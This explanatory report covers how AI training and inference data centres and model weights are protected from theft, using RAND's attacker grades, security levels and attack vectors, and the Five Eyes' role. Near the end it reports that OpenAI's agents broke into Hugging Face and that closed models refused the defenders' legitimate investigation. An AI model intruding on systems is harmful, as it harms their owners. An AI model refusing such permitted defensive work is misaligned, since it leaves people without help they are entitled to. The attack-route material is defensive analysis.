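# Protecting AI training and deployment data centres from cyberattack, and the role of the Five Eyes

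## What an AI data centre holds and what the Five Eyes is

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers for training and running artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts several buildings as one data centre if they are close together (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), run specialised AI hardware, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Some of these sites hold frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Criminals and foreign intelligence services both have reasons to steal or damage them.

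The companies that own and use the sites do most of the work of keeping such attackers out. Governments also play a part, because their intelligence agencies watch many of the same attackers. The Five Eyes is a long-standing intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### From raw data to a working model

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers start building a model by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, filtering out duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that the model can learn from. The model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds examples to the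 network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the intensive arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. The accelerators all work on one model at once, so a fast network has to connect them into a cluster that operators can manage as a single machine.

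With that many chips, something is nearly always breaking, so the training software periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, to storage. After a failure, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, draft guidance from the US standards body NIST treats this kind of software, along with durable hardware, as part of what makes a site resilient. A checkpoint for restarting a run usually also holds the training algorithm's running totals, which make it several times larger than the weights alone. A checkpoint from late in the run is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, and a long run can leave many checkpoints on the disks.

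After pre-training, the developer refines the model, either by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This produces more versions of the weights. The developer then adds product features such as filters and a chat interface, and copies the finished weights to the machines that will answer customers' requests. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each time the developer updates the weights after release, it has to copy them to those machines again.

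So there is always more than one copy of the weights to guard, and some copies may be outside data centres. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) remarked informally that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Companies may well have become stricter about this since.

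How big is the thing that needs guarding? Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of weights, but one trillion is a convenient round figure. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

At 8 bits per weight the figure halves. Two terabytes is a lot to send over a home internet connection, but it fits on a pocket-sized disk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the resulting file and suitable computers can run the model.

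### The parts of a cluster

NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, publishes the DGX SuperPOD, a reference design for customers building a cluster. The biggest developers build larger systems, often with other companies' chips, but use much the same kinds of parts.

The basic unit in NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* is a server with eight accelerators. Ordinary processors in the same server act as the host computer, which runs the operating system, loads data and starts the accelerators' work. The eight accelerators have 2.1 terabytes of fast memory between them, just enough for a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. In practice the operator would store the weights at fewer bits or spread them over several servers, because answering requests also takes memory. Sixty-four servers make up a module with 512 accelerators, and builders add modules as they need them. NVIDIA's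 *Network Fabrics* sets out a layout with 512 servers, or 4,096 accelerators, which is still small compared with a frontier training run.

Four networks run through this design, and it matters a good deal to a defender which one an intruder has reached.

The compute network connects the accelerators to each other and carries their intermediate results. Each accelerator has two connections of 400 gigabits per second. A separate storage network connects the servers to the high-speed disks, where an operator would normally keep training data and checkpoints.

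Users log in over the in-band management network to submit jobs to the scheduler, the program that decides which machines do what. Servers also use this network to fetch software and data from outside the cluster. NVIDIA recommends at least two links of 100 gigabits per second to the customer's corporate network, because customers need to move a lot of data in and out. Two such links could together carry 25 gigabytes per second, enough to transfer 2 terabytes in 80 seconds.

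The out-of-band management network, the least familiar of the four to most outsiders, lets operators control machines even when they have crashed. Most servers have a small extra computer on board, called a baseboard management controller. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023), these controllers work separately from the operating system, so an administrator can manage a server remotely even when it is shut down. An intruder with the same access would operate at a lower level than most of the server's security software. CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued their guidance on these controllers because organisations often neglect to secure them.

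In NVIDIA's design, the out-of-band network connects to nearly all the equipment, including servers, switches, storage and the power units in the racks. Ordinary users don't need access to it, and NVIDIA says the devices on it should be physically isolated from them. The layout in *Network Fabrics* is slightly less strict. The out-of-band network has its own switches at the edge, but further in, its traffic shares a physical network with in-band traffic, and only the configuration of the switches keeps the two apart. This is a normal way to build networks, but a wrong setting or an attacker who controls the switches could remove a barrier that separate cabling would have kept in place.

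An AI data centre also includes the equipment that runs the building. Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so pumps and chillers have to run whenever the computers do. Other computers control this equipment, the fire suppression and the door locks, and engineers call the whole layer operational technology. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that people were not thinking about this layer, and that whoever compromised it could "essentially shut down all those computers". His firm sells security advice, but the point about cooling is hard to dispute. NVIDIA asks the customer to provide a building management system for integration with the cluster, so there will usually be some path between the building's systems and the cluster.

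### Who owns and runs what

The largest AI data centre by current power is in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's update of 6 November 2026 puts the computing hardware alone at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects the true value to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Its lead over the next two sites, at 946 and 824 megawatts, is well inside that margin, so the ranking is uncertain. The trend is clearer. On Epoch AI's figures, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

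Companies that develop frontier models often do not own the computers they use. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of sites owned by Amazon, the cloud company Fluidstack and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is also a competitor. OpenAI uses sites owned by Microsoft and Oracle, and G42 is building one for it in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a Five Eyes country. Meta, by contrast, owns the sites it uses.

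In a rented site, several companies usually divide the work. The developer writes the training code, decides which of its staff can reach the weights, and runs the product. The cloud provider owns the servers and networks, and its staff control access to the out-of-band network. If the provider has put its hardware in someone else's building (colocation), the landlord manages the power and cooling and often provides the guards at the gate. The chip maker supplies the accelerators and their low-level software, and may also supply the cluster's management software and technical support.

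A developer can therefore do everything right and still lose its weights through a contractor's mistake on a network it cannot inspect. Even the best-run data centre is little help if one of the developer's employees uses a weak password. A plan to protect a frontier model has to cover all of these companies, whatever grade of attacker it is meant to stop.

### Training and serving

Training and inference need different defences. A large training run needs its accelerators close together, so it tends to occupy a few very large sites, and only the developer's and the operator's staff need access. In principle the operator could cut the cluster off from the internet almost entirely, but that would make it less convenient to fetch data and software from outside.

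Developers cannot isolate inference in that way, because strangers send requests at all hours and the answers have to go back out. The requests come through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets customers' software call the model directly. Developers spread the work over many sites to get enough capacity, and the weights have to be in the memory of the machines that answer requests. If a developer used 100,000 accelerators to serve one model, with a full copy in every eight-accelerator server, there would be 12,500 copies of the weights.

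Training and serving overlap. Epoch AI cautions that one data centre can run many workloads in parallel or divide its machines among several users, so a training cluster may share a campus with machines that serve the public. Training also now includes a good deal of inference, since a developer that rewards a model for good outputs must first have the model produce some. Developers also use new models internally, sometimes before anyone outside has access. An operator that wants different rules for training and serving therefore has to separate the two itself.

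### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact* traces it to meetings that began in February 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* includes several agreements from 1943 and 1944 on particular German and Japanese tasks, followed by the general agreement that the two countries signed on 5 March 1946. The general agreement covered signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications, and NSA (2021) describes its aim as sharing as much as possible with minimal restrictions. It was first called the BRUSA Agreement and was renamed the UKUSA Agreement in 1955. The two countries extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence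 Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

People now use "Five Eyes" for several bodies with different jobs. The signals intelligence agencies collect secrets and share them with each other under their own rules. The public-facing cyber security agencies publish warnings and advice, and companies can contact them directly. In four of the countries the cyber security agency is part of the signals intelligence agency, as the signatures on the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) show. In the United States, CISA is a separate civilian agency, although the NSA also has a cyber security directorate. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how the centre writes guidance for New Zealand organisations and gives its staff access to frontier models so that they can study the risks.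 The politicians meet separately, at the Five Country Ministerial. In August 2026 home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney and promised closer work with industry, including "timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). Most of these ministers do not command the signals agencies. Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* lists the British Home Secretary and the US Secretary of Homeland Security among those present, but GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

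| Country | Signals intelligence agency | Public-facing cyber security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCSB |
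| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separate from NSA |

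## Deciding what to protect and against whom

A company that runs frontier models can't guard everything equally well. It has to decide which of its assets would do the most damage in someone else's hands, and how capable an attacker it should be able to stop. The two decisions depend on each other, because more valuable assets attract more capable attackers.

### What there is to lose

Model weights are usually the first thing to protect. Many people in the field now use the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. The paper focuses on weights because a single file holds the result of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. To use a stolen file, a thief needs only computers for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training. RAND put the price of inference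 in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of output, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A small-time thief will still have trouble getting the hardware, since large models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out.

If a developer's model weights are stolen, it can't control how people use the stolen copy. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently banned accounts that had misused its model, Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees. Someone with their own copy of a model can remove its safeguards and use it without anyone monitoring them. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy the way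 it can reset a stolen password.

Research methods and code are also worth stealing, because they help a rival build its own models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

Training data usually matters less, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell it to others. Data that a developer has commissioned from experts matters more, because a rival can't simply buy it.

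Theft of customer data, by contrast, mostly harms the customers, who paste contracts, medical histories and source code into chat windows. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic told reporters that the data included business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records. The harm from exposing such records is fairly mild, but exposing stored conversations would have been much worse.

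Finally, customers need the service to be correct and to keep running. An attacker who alters the weights or the training data could make a model give bad answers in chosen situations, and one who shuts a site down stops the work of everyone who depends on it. Neither attack requires stealing secrets, so defences that look for leaks may miss both. RAND's framework leaves out both kinds of attack, along with customer data, so a data centre could meet a high RAND level and still be easy to shut down.

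### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service might run an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another. Each grade has a rough upper limit on the people, time and money that go into a single operation. RAND's later report on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the definitions:

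| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
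| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC1 covers hobbyists, and OC2 covers many professional hackers who work alone. OC4 covers the routine operations of the leading state hacking groups, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the operations that the most capable states reserve for their few highest-priority targets.

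OC3 covers attackers as different as a famous criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher who has no budget but can already log in. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap.

The budget column overstates what an attack costs a state, because an intelligence service that has already found a secret way into widely used software can use it on the next victim for very little extra. RAND makes this point too, and adds that several national security experts it interviewed said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a developer can't take much comfort from the short list of known cases. It also has to guess how high a priority it is for a foreign intelligence service.

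### What "thwart" promises

RAND gives each grade of attacker a security level with the same number, from SL1 to SL5, and words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, an SL3 system can likely thwart criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by the leading states. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

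To thwart an operation here means to stop it from stealing the weights. RAND doesn't attach a percentage to "likely" or "most", and this matters a lot against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each operation has a 10% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because both sides learn from a failure. But a country that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year could direct ten of them against one developer.

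RAND also estimates the minimum measures for each level, with each level adding to the ones below it. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 even authorised staff work with them through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and at SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

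These lists are based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of past attacks, and nobody has published a test of a frontier developer's defences against a real OC5 operation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the benchmarks as information for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible", though a draft standard for SL5 has appeared since. Developers today may be some way below SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that puts both companies at or just under level 3.

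RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign country trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that protecting them will be much harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. A company that trains in one country and rents data centres in several others therefore has to judge the risk from the host government separately for each site.

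### Ideas are harder to keep in than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to "algorithmic insights", their term for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better network design, a more efficient way to refine a trained model, or a way to run it on less hardware. The report draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts in AI and security, so it too is based on informed opinion.

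Weights are easier to protect than insights because they fill terabytes and few people ever need to read the whole file. An important insight might take two sentences to explain, and it can be in the code, in a slide deck, on a whiteboard and in the heads of fifty engineers who need it for their work. The experts at the workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't prevent leaks of this kind.

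Competitors can also learn a company's insights by observing its products. Once a company sells a model that visibly works through a problem before answering, every competitor knows the approach is worth trying. Other techniques leave no trace in the product, so a company has some chance of keeping them secret.

The new report lists 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The additions include getting staff to reveal information in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and recruiting former employees. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They have not yet proved the charge. A hidden recorder would be a fairly good way to steal ideas, though it would be almost useless for stealing weights.

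The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one very large repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now read all of it. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories and that the large one doesn't contain the model weights.

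The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research into parts and letting each person see only what they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the security levels for weights because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Compartmentalisation is an informal habit at ISL2 and becomes a formal system at ISL3, with labelled documents and a programme to watch for insider threats. ISL4 adds encryption between the compartments, strict travel rules and searches on the way out. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, remote work on the protected insights stops, and the company may have to house staff on site.

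This would be a miserable way to do research, and it might also defeat its own purpose, since good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Most of the experts at the workshop didn't dispute that the strictest measures were costly or that strong security needed them, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were essential against states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted that they were worth the money.

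Whether stolen weights or a stolen training method is worth more depends on the thief. Anyone with enough hardware to run the weights can use them immediately. A training method is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it for successive generations of models, though its value declines over time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so a method that gives a large advantage today may be ordinary in two years, or someone else may have found it independently.

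### Two developers, two answers

A hypothetical Company A sells access to a chat model somewhat better than the best free alternatives, and its tests have found nothing in the model that would seriously help anyone cause mass harm. RAND's SL2 would be too low for this company because it would not stop organised criminals and does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers both. It would still leave the company open to a routine operation by a capable state, which is a serious gap but may be a tolerable one. A theft would mostly harm Company A and its shareholders, and a state could get something nearly as good by waiting a few months for a free model to catch up.

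Company A could reasonably settle for ISL2 for its methods, plus a few measures from the level above. RAND expects companies to pick different levels for weights and insights. Any further money is probably better spent on protecting customer data and keeping the service running, since customers would miss these first.

The answer changes if a later test shows that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. A theft would then harm many people who never dealt with Company A. The weights would need SL4, and the company should reach it before training ends so that it also protects the late checkpoints.

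Company B's newest model can do most of the work of its own researchers. A thief could use it to design the next model and then the one after it. A state might commit a thousand people and a billion dollars to stealing such a model, so Company B needs SL5. Staying at SL3 would leave it open to attacks that leading states carry out all the time. SL4 should stop most of those attacks but not a state's top-priority operation, and Company B has every reason to expect one.

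Company B can't buy SL5 off the shelf, and some of the measures take years to put in place. RAND advises a company that has to climb several levels in a few years to start on the slow measures from the higher levels now, while it is still finishing the lower ones. Company B has one advantage over Company A, because a model that mainly does internal research doesn't have to answer requests from the public. The company could delay a public release and keep the model in one or two isolated clusters until the defences are ready.

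Company B also can't leave its insights at ISL2. If the weights are behind eight layers of security but 400 people can open the document containing the training recipe, a sensible spy will steal the document. Any state able to mount an OC5 operation is likely to have the engineers to use the recipe, and quite possibly the computers.

Governments may need to pay for some security, because companies bear only part of the damage from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20% to 10%, and that a theft would cost Company B $1 billion. The security is then worth up to $100 million a year to the company. If a theft would also do $9 billion of damage to everybody else, the same security is worth up to $1 billion a year to society as a whole, but no board will approve the extra spending for the public's benefit. Gekker, Steratore and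 colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of them disclose that they work for, or own shares in, a firm that sells security services to AI developers and might profit from this, but the calculation above does not depend on their view.

Competition further weakens AI companies' incentive to invest in security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security. A source told The Indian Express that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

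### Does theft buy enough to justify the cost?

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI calculation put it at three months and 7 points. This raises the question of whether it is worth spending heavily to prevent the theft of a closed model if anyone can get a similar one for free a few months later.

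For a model like Company A's, this is largely right, which is why SL3 may be enough there. But four months is an average over a broad set of abilities, and the lag is longer in some that matter more. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. The four-month average may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. The essay acknowledges that its data are imperfect, and part of the difference may arise because testers run some open models through outside hosting companies that degrade them. Still, if the factor applied to Epoch AI's four-month average, the true lag would be seven or eight months.

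These comparisons also start from models that outsiders can test. A thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model and gain the months before its release on top of the usual lag.

Delaying the theft of a model is useful even if the delay is short. If a new model can find security holes that older ones miss, its developer can let the makers of important software use it first and fix the holes before attackers have anything comparable. They would have no time to do this if the model were stolen on the first day, but six months would be a decent amount.

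The case for protection gets much stronger once AI does a large share of AI research. Suppose Company B's model triples the speed of its research, while the best open-weight developer starts four months behind and continues at the old speed. After a year, Company B has made 36 months of progress at the old pace and its rival has made 12, so the gap has grown from 4 months to 28. This overstates Company B's lead, because the rival will have an equally capable model after four months and may then speed up just as much. In that case the gap settles at 12 months of old-pace progress, and the rival remains four calendar months behind. In either case, a thief who took the weights on the first day and had as much computing power as Company B could avoid the whole gap.

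The argument depends heavily on the condition about computing power. A thief with a tenth of the accelerators can run roughly a tenth as many AI researchers, and will have less capacity for their experiments too. Nobody knows whether tripling is realistic, because research may be held up by steps that a faster researcher can't speed up, such as long training runs. So the argument supports SL5 for a particular kind of model, against the few thieves with very large data centres of their own, but not for everything a frontier developer makes.

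Distillation raises a different doubt, because it lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of four US developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Answers that include the model's reasoning can be especially useful for this. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that exposed model reasoning, which might make distillation cheaper.

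Weight security, however good, can't stop an attacker from copying a model's capabilities by buying access and collecting its outputs. A developer has to protect those outputs as well, for instance by limiting how many requests one account can make and looking for patterns of use that no ordinary customer would produce.

But distillation is a poor substitute for theft. The rival still needs a decent model of its own to start from, and has to pay for the training. It gets an imitation that is strongest on the kinds of questions it asked. The developer's safeguards also apply to every request, so the model may refuse the dangerous questions whose answers a hostile state wants most. And distillation works only on a model that the rival can query, which rules out one that Company B keeps for internal use. Distillation may well be the better option for a competitor who wants a good, cheap chat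 product, which is another reason for Company A not to pay for SL5.

Some also worry that this secrecy leaves powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and the governments close to them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws. Several of the signatories would profit from wide use of open models, since they sell the chips or cloud computing that such models run on. But a good example supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

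This is a reason for developers to publish some models and give trusted defenders fuller access to others, but not to guard closed models badly, because a thief doesn't share the model with the public. If a foreign intelligence service steals Company B's weights and keeps quiet about it, the number of organisations with that power goes from one to two, and the second answers to nobody outside its own government. Good security also lets the developer publish the weights later, once it understands the risks better, whereas it can't reverse a theft.

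The worry applies more to the upper insight levels than to securing the weights, which doesn't reduce what outsiders can learn about a company's conduct. Splitting researchers into compartments, reviewing what they publish and restricting whom they meet could leave very few people who know what the company is building, and even fewer who could raise the alarm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list protected channels for whistleblowers as early as ISL2. A company at ISL4 or ISL5 would need them much more, and would also need someone outside the compartments with the clearance to hear the complaint.

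## How attackers get into a training or inference cluster

Once a developer has decided which grade of attacker to defend against, it needs to know how that attacker could get in. RAND lists 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. Its researchers looked for evidence that each method had worked in a real attack on some digital system. Where they found no public evidence, they kept a method only if several experts said they knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

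### Nine categories of attack

The remedies in this table are common ones, and none of them closes its route completely.

| RAND's category (number of methods) | What is exposed | What helps to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws in software, including flaws its makers don't know about | Fast updates, less software, tight limits on what each program can reach |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Passwords and digital keys | Hardware security keys, credentials that expire, minimal permissions |
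| Undermining the access control system (4) | The login system itself | Well-tested products and a second, independent check |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings, forgotten copies, side entrances | An inventory of every copy and automatic checks of settings |
| AI-specific methods (5) | Machine learning software, and the model's inputs and outputs | Isolating the software that handles requests, limiting queries |
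| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Cables, stray signals, networks with no outside connection | Encryption, shielding, control of portable storage |
| Physical access (7) | Servers, offices and staff devices | Guards, locks, hardware that resists tampering |
| Supply chain (3) | Software, equipment and services from other companies | Checking suppliers and limiting what each can reach |
| Human intelligence (5) | Staff | Vetting, and requiring two people for sensitive actions |

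Security teams at banks and hospitals would recognise most of these methods. Some also cost less than people expect. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND also estimated how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These five methods give an idea of the range:

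| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On these estimates, an amateur with a few days and $1,000 has roughly an even chance of tricking an employee into doing something that helps the attack. Bribery is out of reach for lone hackers but quite likely to work for a criminal syndicate. Isolating a network works much better than most defences, since even a routine state operation has at most a 40% chance of getting into an isolated network. A top-priority state operation has at least a 60% chance, so a developer facing one can't rely on isolation alone.

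An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if several harder steps remain, so the scores don't measure the chance of a complete theft. The experts imagined an average technology company with only SL1 protection, which a frontier developer should comfortably exceed. But when they scored a method for overcoming a specific defence, they assumed that defence was in place.

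The estimates are also less reliable for the attackers that matter most. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3, but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and recruiting staff, and about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do. Still, the scores show that some methods are mainly a threat from states. An OC5 operation gets the top score on 20 of the 38 methods. Nine methods, including armed break-ins and planting a spy among job applicants, score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for states. (RAND's text gives eight, but its table shows nine.) A company worried only about criminals can largely ignore those nine.

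A thief usually has to combine several methods, which is why independent layers of defence help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must get past three barriers and has a 70% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the theft succeeds with probability

0.7³ ≈ 34%.

A fourth barrier of the same quality would reduce this to 24%. If there were instead three separate ways past the first barrier, each with a 70% chance of working, the attacker would get past it 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% of the time, and the chance of a theft would rise to about 48%. Closing an extra route is therefore worthwhile even if it leads only partway to the weights. The calculation underestimates the risk if one administrator's password opens all three barriers, because they then act as a single barrier.

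### Where AI sites are unusually exposed

Attackers can get in through the management controllers on servers, which work at a lower level than most security software. The closest method on RAND's list is using an alternative, less secure means of access, which scores 2 at OC3 and 4 at OC5. Servers in an AI cluster are nearly identical, so if one controller still has its factory password or an old flaw, thousands of others probably do too. The operator should isolate the controllers' network, update the controllers' software along with everything else, and make administrators go through a gateway that records what they do.

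Clusters also depend on a lot of shared software. All jobs go through the same scheduler, and researchers' jobs use dozens of free software packages that strangers maintain. A flaw in the scheduler could let one user's job reach another's data, and a malicious package would run with whatever access the researcher has. RAND gives OC3 attackers a score of 4 both for finding flaws in machine learning software and for planting malicious code in it.

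Planting malicious code may now be easier than RAND thought in 2024, when it gave amateurs a score of only 1 for attacks through third-party code that a company builds into its own. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for a 2026 report gave software supply chain attacks high scores for every grade of attacker, including amateurs (OC1). They were considering the theft of research secrets, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone can contribute to much of the free software that AI developers use. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its own store of reviewed packages and preventing the cluster from fetching any others. Researchers will object, with some justification, that a package they need today may take a week to approve.

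Researchers' access to the weights is harder to restrict. Researchers refine models, test them and study how they work, and the easiest arrangement is to let them copy the weights wherever they like. RAND argues that most of this work doesn't require free access to the full weights. A researcher can send an experiment to the machine that holds the weights and get back only the results. This protects against both a dishonest researcher and a thief who has stolen an honest researcher's password. It works less well for experiments that the software's designers didn't foresee, and a developer that grants too many exceptions will soon have extra copies of the weights all over its network.

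Attackers can compromise hardware before it arrives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered this much harder than compromising software, especially for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. It therefore mainly concerns companies defending against states. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that high demand for AI hardware has led to material shortages of GPUs and memory chips. A company in a hurry may buy from a reseller it knows little about, or connect new servers before anybody has checked their low-level software. Companies can do that check by testing new machines on a separate network first. Checking the chips themselves is much harder, and is part of protecting weights in use.

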